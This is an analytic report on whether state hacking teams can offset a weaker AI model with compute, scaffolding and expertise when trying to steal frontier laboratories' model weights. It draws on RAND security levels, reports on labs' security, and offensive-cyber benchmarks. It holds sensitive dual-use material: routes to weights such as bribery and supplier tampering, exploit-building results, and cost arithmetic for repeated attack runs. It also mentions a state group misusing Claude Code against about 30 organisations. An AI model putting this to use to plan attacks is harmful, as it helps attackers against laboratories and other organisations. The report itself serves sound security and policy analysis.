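# Can elite state hackers make up for a weaker AI model with expertise, compute and scaffolding?

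## State hacking teams, AI laboratories and the claim at issue

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A company produces them by running a huge amount of text and other data through a large cluster of computers while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the model's answers. The result of all this training is stored in one set of files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model. The companies that train the most capable models, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, are called frontier laboratories. Their weights are an obvious target for state operators, who are hackers working for a government, or at its direction, with its money, time and intelligence support.

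Both sides of that contest now use AI, but their models are rarely equal. A laboratory has its own newest model, sometimes before any customer can use it. A foreign hacking team must use a model built by companies in its own country, a commercial service that may ban it, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. The model gap is the difference in hacking-relevant ability between the defender's best model and the attacker's best model. The claim at issue is that this gap matters little when the attackers are the best state teams, because their skilled people, computing power and custom software make up for a weaker model.

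### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the American research organisation RAND in 2024, is still the standard account of the problem. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI laboratories. The report focuses on weights because they combine the computing power, data and algorithmic techniques that a rival would otherwise have to assemble separately. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two models that newer ones have long since overtaken.

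To use a stolen copy, a thief needs only the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, and inference compute, the computation spent on running a trained model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Engineers measure inference compute in dollars or in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, each roughly three quarters of an English word. In 2024 RAND estimated that running a frontier model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price a million dollars buys at least 200 billion tokens, or about 150 billion words. Later models may well cost more to run, but the expense would still be small for a government.

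The thief also escapes supervision. A laboratory that sells access to a model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do this with a stolen copy run elsewhere. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares stolen weights with stolen research ideas. The ideas may be more valuable in the long run because they help to build every later model, but only someone with the computers, data and engineers to act on them can benefit. A weight file gives its holder "immediate, deployable capability".

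In December 2026 it became clearer what that capability might include. The US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. It and other US officials added that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread, Daily Sabah reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. An intelligence service that reads other countries' messages would want the models behind such discoveries.

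### How large a state operation is

RAND classifies attackers by the size and skill of the operation, regardless of country. It defines five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop an operation of that capacity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint both scales in full.

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget | Typical cases | Level that should stop it |
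|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people from varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
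| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 |

State operators therefore work at two levels, OC4 and OC5. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Operations at both levels draw on advantages that no criminal gang can buy, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications networks. RAND cites 231 cyber operations by US spy agencies in 2011, and a remark by the FBI director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. These figures come from leaks and testimony. RAND's government interviewees said that the great majority of the top-tier attacks they knew of had never become public, so anyone who judges these teams by public cases will probably underestimate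 them.

Much of their digital work relies on exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a software flaw to gain unauthorised control. The most valuable exploits use a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. RAND notes that estimates of the cost of buying or developing an exploit for, say, a web browser are a poor guide to what a state pays per target, because the state has already built the team that finds such flaws and can use one flaw in many operations.

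RAND lists 38 routes to the weights in nine categories. Many need no exploit, including bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate, tampering with a supplier's equipment and walking into the building. RAND judged eight of the 38 feasible for states and probably out of reach for less capable attackers. Spending on one category does nothing to close the others, so a laboratory with flawless software can still lose its weights through a forgotten second copy or an indebted engineer who takes a bribe.

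RAND hedges its definitions of the security levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" criminals and insiders, while an SL5 system could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority state operations. RAND added in 2024 that reaching SL5 was not then possible. The levels rest on expert judgement, with little measurement, and the experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation.

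### Where the laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below it. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories could do a lot more and should have to. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the paper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta also lists what Rosen says better protection would take: cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly, and giving fewer employees access. All of these could slow research, which partly explains why the companies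 have not done more.

Anthropic disputed how the paper characterised the reviews, saying that RAND had done them without access to its internal systems. The objection has some force, since an outsider can miss defences as easily as weaknesses. But according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Anthropic's own risk report from August described sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer, itself included, met that bar. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports much the same admission. This admission is stronger evidence than the anonymous sources' claims because it runs against the company's interest. OpenAI replied, according to the Greek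 outlet Newsit in *OpenAI και Anthropic*, that model security is among its main priorities and that it has several layers of protection, some of which use AI.

Other judgements are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3 and describes some lapses that did not take an elite team to exploit. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. In April 2026 unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given a contractor. They could use the model, which is much less serious than stealing its weights. In the undated talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and stressed that this was a personal estimate. In another talk, *AI companies are not on track to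 secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team argued that the industry was not yet ready for state attackers. All these people use RAND's vocabulary and some probably talk to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate audits would be, but none of them places a frontier laboratory at SL4.

Finishing SL3 would not change that, because its controls address organised crime and insiders. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) breaks the level down into 262 controls against 31 kinds of attack. RAND's researchers thought an organisation could put them in place within six to 12 months.

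If the reviews are roughly right, a first-rate state team has a good chance of stealing the weights today with the tradecraft it had before language models existed. The claim that the model gap matters little would then be true but uninteresting, because the attackers could succeed without AI.

The claim matters more at higher security levels, because a modest difference in an attacker's ability should count for more against a stronger defence. RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose, for illustration, that a team has a 70 per cent chance of getting through any one layer. It beats two layers about half the time (0.7² = 0.49) and eight layers about one time in seventeen (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058). If a better model raises its chance at each layer to 80 per cent, its odds against two layers rise from 49 to 64 per cent, while its odds against eight almost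 triple, to 17 per cent. Real layers are neither equal nor fully independent, and a bribed employee may bypass several at once, but a better model should still make more difference against eight layers than against two.

The gap could also matter sooner for weaker attackers. RAND's scale ranks attackers by people, time and money. Its feasibility scores describe 2024, and RAND warned that some might change substantially. A model that does part of the work of a hundred specialists might let a team of ten operate one level higher on that scale than its headcount suggests, and the quality of the model would then matter a great deal.

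### The claim in five premises

For the claim to hold against a laboratory that ordinary tradecraft cannot already beat, five things have to be true.

1. The state's model is only somewhat weaker. "Somewhat" has to mean months. Nickel and Miller (2026), in *'It's a hurricane warning'*, a Politico article from June, gave the United States at most six to 12 months before Beijing could compete with models such as Mythos. A gap of several years would sink the argument at the start.

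2. More inference compute, better scaffolds and human expertise each raise what the weaker model achieves. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, checks and a division of labour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that scaffolding and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) are cheap enough for small teams to amplify public models. The inputs may overlap, though. An expert who mostly catches errors that a good scaffold would also catch adds less than either figure taken alone would suggest.

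3. State teams have these inputs and use them. An OC5 budget settles the first half. On the second, the Financial Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model tests limits of global cyber defences* describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a group it believed to be Chinese and state-sponsored manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, to go after about 30 organisations and got into a small number. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, the copying of a model's abilities by training another on its outputs, none involved its strongest models. Both accounts cover only what Anthropic caught on its own service.

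4. The gains survive contact with a defender who is watching. Extra compute often buys extra attempts, and attempts against a live network can set off alarms. A team that studies a copy of the same software on its own machines makes no noise.

5. The laboratory cannot stay ahead by adding the same inputs to its stronger model. It too has experts and computing power, and it has its own source code. Defenders elsewhere may get the same help: OpenAI, in a cybersecurity action plan, argues for giving strong cyber models to a broad range of them. So something else would have to hold the laboratory back, such as slow repairs or staff who resist controls.

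The argument depends on the last premise more than it seems to. If scaffolds and compute lift both sides by the same amount, the gap stays the same, however large the attacker's gains. It narrows where returns run out, for example when software has a limited number of flaws and both models find nearly all of them. It also narrows if the attacker can spend freely and the defender cannot.

Some of RAND's interviewees thought no defence would be a real hurdle to an OC5 operation. Their view leans towards the claim and goes further, because it implies that the attacker's model hardly matters. Fist, Khan and colleagues see the gap as useful time, and in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* they want the United States to extend its lead over China "to buy more time to manage risks". In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter urging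 organisations to fix the weaknesses already in their own software, as Insurance Journal reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). That advice fits the second view, since it would make sense if the lead were real and short.

### What counts as a match

People who say a weaker model can "match" a stronger one may mean quite different things, and evidence for one meaning is often mistaken for evidence of another.

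They may mean that, with extra compute and a good scaffold, the weaker model solves as many benchmark problems as the stronger one. Such results are easy to produce and easy to misread. A benchmark usually has no defender, and good models look alike when they all score near its maximum. The comparison is also unfair if only the weaker model gets the extra compute and scaffold.

They may mean an equal rate of finding flaws in real software. This is closer to the contest over weights, but the overlap between the flaws each side finds matters as much as the number. Suppose, hypothetically, that a laboratory's systems contain 50 exploitable flaws. The laboratory's model finds 45, which its engineers fix, and the attackers' model finds 15. If the two sets of finds are unrelated, one in ten of the attackers' flaws is still open on average, so they have one or two they can use despite finding a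 third as many as the laboratory. If the weaker model finds only easy flaws that the stronger model also finds, the attackers have none they can use. Which case is closer to the truth is an empirical question, and much of the dispute over the model gap depends on the answer.

Or they may mean success in taking the weights. This does not require parity, because the attackers choose the moment and can pick a route, such as a supplier or an employee, where the laboratory's better model helps little. They can also try again. RAND notes that its scores describe a single operation and that the overall odds rise with the number of attempts. For example, ten independent attempts with a 5 per cent chance each give about a 40 per cent chance of at least one success.

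However, the attackers have to complete every step, and the last one, copying out the weights, is difficult because frontier weights take up terabytes. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored, though its experts disagreed strongly about whether such limits work without hurting legitimate use. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to copy out, giving the laboratory that long to notice.

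## How far behind a state team's model is likely to be

The claim's first premise is that a state team's model trails the laboratory's by months rather than years. Outsiders can't test the models a government's hackers use, so public estimates are based on the best open-weight models. Any state can run these unobserved, so its hackers should have something at least as good. The strongest open-weight models in the 2026 tests came from Chinese companies, including Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, so these models are a reasonable guide to what a Chinese team has. A state without a strong AI industry may have nothing better than the open-weight models.

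### Months, scores and tasks

The model gap can be a length of time, a difference in scores, or a list of tasks only one of the two models can do. To measure the gap in months, a tester finds the older closed model (available only through its developer's service) that performs about as well as today's best open-weight model, and counts the time between the two releases.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put the model's hacking ability level with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June, a gap of four months. But CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 scored well below two other US models on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model receives a vulnerable copy of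 V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI checks each exploit against 16 milestones, which run from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4 per cent of the milestones, against 40.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

A third comparison uses CyScenarioBench, a suite of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages but solved none of the challenges. Closed models had begun to solve some early in 2026.

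A four-month lag can mean a small or very large difference in ability, depending on how fast the best models improved in that time. CAISI also places models on a common scale where 400 points equal a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If the stronger model has an even chance, a model 400 points behind will succeed about one time in eleven.

### The lag between open and closed models

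The fullest measurement of the lag in months is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on two sorts of exercise. The short exercises were 70 tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacks on websites and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen are for a technical person who knows little about security, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with ten or more years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

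The long exercises took place on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for testing attacks. The main one, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier. AISI therefore estimated an overall lag of 4 to 7 months. In earlier internal tests, it had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January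 and September 2025.

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It is also unclear from a stalled run whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The short-task result looks more reliable. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same older closed models, so the estimated lag was not caused by a tight token limit.

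AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models because it did no special elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. A state team would do that work.

The open models were also cheaper, especially DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ. At the advertised prices, a team could buy about 70 V4-Pro runs on a range for the price of one Opus run, though this helps only if extra runs of a weaker model are useful.

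Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a slightly longer lag. Its *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model and the best open-weight one on Epoch's cyber index, matched the score the best closed model had reached six to seven months before. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits.

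It is less clear whether open models lag further in hacking than in other work. On Epoch AI's general index, they had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, which suggests that their lag in hacking is longer. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking, where it matched a model from February 2026, than in general ability, where it matched one from December 2025.

These figures all give the age of the closed model that today's open models match. That age equals the time open models will need to match today's best closed model only if progress is steady, and in April 2026 it was not. AISI called that month's jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 some of the largest it had seen, and warned that its 4 to 7 month figure for the lag did not predict whether open models would repeat them.

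Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind the old trend, they will reach Mythos Preview's level 11 to 14 months after April 2026, between March and June 2027. They will get there sooner if they speed up as well. Politico's June estimate of at most 6 to 12 months ends at about the same time.

The October finding of a six-to-seven-month lag is consistent with this. Six to seven months before the finding is roughly when Mythos Preview was announced, on 7 April. The lag would be about that long if the best open model had overtaken nearly every model older than Mythos Preview but not Mythos Preview itself. In that case the measured lag will grow by a month every month until an open model catches up with Mythos Preview.

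### Kimi K3 and the top of the scale

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives ExploitBench scores of 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3, 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 for the US leaders. An earlier CAISI run gave GLM-5.2 21.4 per cent, so differences of a few points mean little, but the 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the US average is meaningful.

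The gap was widest at the last stage of the benchmark, arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 reached this stage on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest US models reached it on 20 on average. An exploit that stops earlier may crash the browser or read some of its memory, but it does not give control of the target, so it may be useless to an attacker who needs that.

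On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. In July it completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The first model to finish the range was Mythos Preview, in April, as described in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Kimi K3 was therefore a little over three months behind in finishing it once, and further behind in finishing it reliably.

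UK AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary. They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and Kimi K3's overall score is based on ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the system-level safeguards on the US models, so the results reflect those models at full strength. That is the right comparison here, because a laboratory defending its own weights can also switch them off.

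Irregular tested Kimi K3 on its own machines and got a similar result. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model in its tests to solve a CyScenarioBench challenge, and closed models had first done so only a few months earlier. On FrontierCyber, a harder suite that asks for new flaws in real software and hardware, it made progress but produced no verified solution. Irregular thinks the open models lack reliability over long operations more than they lack security knowledge. If so, skilled operators could more easily make up for a weaker model, because putting a model back on track is easier than teaching it something it doesn't know.

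The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why a model can do well on general benchmarks but so poorly on exploits. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained this way would pick up general knowledge and programming but few exploit skills. The accusation is unproven, and not all Chinese models show this pattern. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. But if The Decoder is right, a government with its own records of past exploits could supply some of the missing training material.

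### A closer result in November

An open model came much closer in a test by Vals AI, which evaluates AI models. WIRED reported the test in November 2026, and the Romanian news agency Mediafax summarised the results. Vals built two simulated company networks. In the simpler one, the model had to break in through a public website, and in the harder one it had to take over one company's network and use it to reach another organisation's. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, available only through a restricted programme, achieved about 81 per cent of the objectives, and an open-weight model from DeepSeek achieved 73 per cent.

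The gap was wider on the harder network, where OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives (87 per cent) and DeepSeek's achieved 21 (68 per cent). If the overall figures are plain averages of the two networks, DeepSeek's model must have done slightly better on the simpler one, with about 78 per cent against 75. That agrees with Mediafax's remark that it matched or slightly beat OpenAI's model in some trials. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

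| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model or models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, share of milestones, July | Kimi K3: 32.2% | Leading US models: 76.2% |
| ExploitBench, full code execution, July | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Leading US models: 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average step, July | Kimi K3: 17 of 32 | Leading US models: 28.5 of 32 |
| The Last Ones, completed runs, July | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | Two best: 6 and 7 of 10 |
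| Vals, both networks, November | DeepSeek: 73% | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak: 81% |
| Vals, harder network, November | DeepSeek: 21 of 31 | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak: 27 of 31 |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the testers score the models. Vals gave credit for each objective reached, and partial credit makes the gap look smaller. In the same runs of The Last Ones, Kimi K3 achieved 60 per cent of what the US leaders did by average steps completed, but only about 15 per cent of what the two best models did by completed runs. Easy tasks also hide differences. In AISI's July study, 43 of the 70 short tasks belong to the two lowest difficulty levels, where good models of any origin tend to succeed.

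The kind of task matters too. Crossing a badly defended network mostly takes known techniques and patience, whereas building an exploit for a modern browser engine takes a long series of precise steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins the exploit.

The dates of the tests and the choice of rival model explain more. The Vals test came four months after the Kimi K3 assessment and used a different open model, and GPT-6 Sol Daybreak was not OpenAI's strongest model for the task. The reported results include neither GPT-6 Cyber, a security research model OpenAI had just announced, nor GPT-6 Astra, which it had released in September. Alex Zenla, a co-founder of the security company Edera, told WIRED that open models can already help with advanced attacks, but that American laboratories may have stronger systems they have not released. The July scores are also out of date, since OpenAI says that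 Astra scores 100 per cent on ExploitBench.

Vals gave both models the same number of attempts, but spent between six and 23 times as much on each attempt with OpenAI's model. At equal cost, DeepSeek's model would have had many more attempts. A result from Epoch AI in October suggests that an open model can do a lot on a moderate budget. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. As in ExploitBench, the task is to write a browser exploit starting from a patch. The browser, the scoring and the model all differ, so the result doesn't overturn Kimi K3's score of zero out of 41, but it does make that score look less likely to last.

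The Vals test is thin evidence for near-parity because it used only two networks and the account of it is second-hand. The Kimi K3 assessment gives stronger evidence on exploit building but little on anything else. Together they suggest that a state team with an open model is close to the frontier at moving through ordinary networks but well behind it at the most difficult exploits. Laboratories that are serious about protecting their weights will try to ensure that attackers can reach them only with such exploits.

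### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, shows how much a small gap in time can matter. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no planted route for the attacker to find. The model had to gain control of the research domain, a walled-off part of the network, starting without a login for the research systems there.

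AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (1 December 2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, about two months before GPT-6 Astra. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

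Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success. Within about two months of GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI had cut both time and cost by around 60 per cent on a problem that its July model couldn't solve. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

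AISI lists many reasons why this doesn't prove the models can break into any well-run company. It had disabled the models' safeguards. The range had automatic protection on its machines, but no security staff and no AI system responding to alarms. One Windows defence for stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. A router error also let the models reach internal services from the start, though they were meant to break into the outward-facing machines first.

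These caveats limit what we can conclude about real networks more than what we can conclude about the gap between the models. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably benefited as much as Astra from the absence of defenders and the router error, and it still failed. However, AISI calls its results a floor, and Help Net Security reports its view that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could improve them, which applies to GPT-5.6 Sol too. The test doesn't show whether an expert working with GPT-5.6 Sol would have solved Zero Energy, and the state team's case depends on that kind of pairing.

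The contrast between all and nothing also depends partly on how difficult the range happened to be. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks of graded difficulty. On FrontierCyber, Astra raised the success rate from 14 to 63 per cent on the easy challenges, from 15 to 30 on the medium ones and from 17 to 39 on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges, which Irregular calls Elite. Two months of progress therefore at least doubled the success rate on most of the suite and made all the difference on Zero Energy, but had no effect on the Elite results. A laboratory's defences could match any of these levels of difficulty, and the gap between models matters most when the defences are slightly too difficult for the weaker one.

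Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. Astra was released in early September 2026, so that lag would put them between January and March. They will take longer if Astra was another jump above the trend, as Mythos Preview was.

### The effective gap

The published lag is measured between models that outsiders can test. In a contest over a laboratory's model weights, each side may also have private models. The effective gap is the published lag, plus the laboratory's lead from models it has not released, minus whatever the state gains from its own unreleased or further-trained models.

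| Term | Public evidence | Months used here |
|---|---|---|
| Public lag | AISI: 4 to 7 months; Epoch AI: 6 to 7 months | 4 to 7 |
| Laboratory's unreleased lead | About four weeks or more for GPT-6 Astra | 1 to 3 |
| State's private gains | No measurement | 0 to 3 |

A few dates give a minimum for how long OpenAI has a model before its customers do. In early August 2026 OpenAI was already testing the unreleased Astra, and said it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, the top level of its cybersecurity risk scale. Astra reached its first customers on 3 September, at least four weeks later. The lead on GPT-6.2 Astra may have been shorter. AISI tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November and OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The early August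 and 10 November dates mark when outsiders heard of a model or received it for testing. OpenAI will have had usable versions earlier, but only the company knows how much earlier.

Epoch's index counts Mythos Preview as part of the closed frontier, although Anthropic first gave it only to selected organisations. When the public lag is measured from the announcement of such a model, it already includes the months of restricted access, so the second term should cover only the time before the announcement.

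No one has measured how much a state team can narrow the gap. A government may get its national companies' models before release, which would cancel some of the laboratory's private lead. How much depends on how long Chinese companies keep a finished model to themselves. Moonshot promised to release Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, but there is no public date for when it finished training. Further training on a government's own exploits could narrow the gap more, as could the elicitation that AISI left out. State teams have also used American laboratories' commercial models directly, which can narrow the gap for as long as their accounts stay open and the safeguards allow it.

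Under the assumed ranges, the effective gap is between 4 + 1 − 3 = 2 months and 7 + 3 − 0 = 10 months. The upper figures for the two private terms are guesses, and a secret government model ahead of every company's would make the gap negative. No public evidence points to a gap of several years, so the first premise holds as people usually state it.

It is harder to say whether a gap of months is small enough. Suppose that on 1 December 2026 a state team's model was as good as the best one any laboratory had some months before. OpenAI had Astra by early August, just under four months earlier. If the effective gap was two months, the team had a model of Astra's class and could probably have solved Zero Energy without human help. If it was seven months, the team's model was only as good as those from before GPT-5.6 Sol and would probably have failed every time. The dividing line is about four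 months, well inside the range, so which side the team falls on depends on the two unmeasured terms.

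## Buying results with more computation

OpenAI's July model failed every attempt at Zero Energy. A state team with a model no better than that could still run it for longer or many more times, at very little cost to a government. The claim's second premise depends partly on how much this extra inference compute achieves with the same model.

In a longer run, the model keeps working on a single attempt and can revisit its mistakes and build on what it has found. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of the run gets too long, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary. Repeated runs each start from nothing. Their results differ because models choose their words partly at random, and the operator keeps whichever run succeeds.

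Many short runs are a poor substitute for one long run. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that successful runs at a given task tend to use similar numbers of tokens. Repeating a run that stops well short of that number will therefore rarely produce a success. For example, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network built by AISI, on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Ten runs of 10 million tokens would probably all fail there, while one run of 100 million might succeed.

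Very long runs also become inefficient. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares four AI systems on four benchmarks, at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but by the largest budgets, starting a new run improved results more per token for each system than continuing the old one. A sensible operator would give each run enough tokens to finish the task and use the rest for repeat runs.

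### The arithmetic of repeated runs

Suppose one run succeeds with probability p, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the number of runs needed for a given P is n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p).

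Suppose a strong model succeeds in 20 per cent of its runs and a weak one in 1 per cent. The strong model has a 1 − 0.8³ = 49 per cent chance of at least one success in three runs, and the weak model needs about 67 runs to match that. The table shows what both sets of runs would cost at AISI's published costs for a 100-million-token run on a cyber range, with Claude Opus as the strong model and two open-weight models as alternatives for the weak one.

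| Model | Chance per run | Runs for a 49% chance | Price per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, at Opus's price | 20% | 3 | $85 | $255 |
| Weak, at GLM-5.2's price | 1% | 67 | $46 | $3,082 |
| Weak, at DeepSeek V4-Pro's price | 1% | 67 | $1.19 | $80 |

The weak model needs about 22 times as many runs, so it is cheaper overall only if each run costs less than one twenty-second as much. V4-Pro's runs are that cheap, but GLM-5.2's are not. The example probably makes V4-Pro look better than it is, because V4-Pro did so badly on The Last Ones that its real chance of finishing may be far below 1 per cent.

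Both totals leave out the cost of finding the one run that worked. That cost is unusually low in hacking. The hidden string in a capture-the-flag challenge is either right or wrong, and a working exploit gives its user control of the target, so software can discard the failures without anyone reading them.

The comparison changes if a person has to check each run. Irregular has proposed cost per success as a measure of whether a hacking task is economical. If a run costs c, checking it costs v, and it succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success is (c + v) / p. With free checking, the strong model costs $425 per success and the weak one, at V4-Pro's price, costs $119. The strong model becomes cheaper once checking a run costs more than about $3.20, which pays for perhaps a minute or two of a specialist's time.

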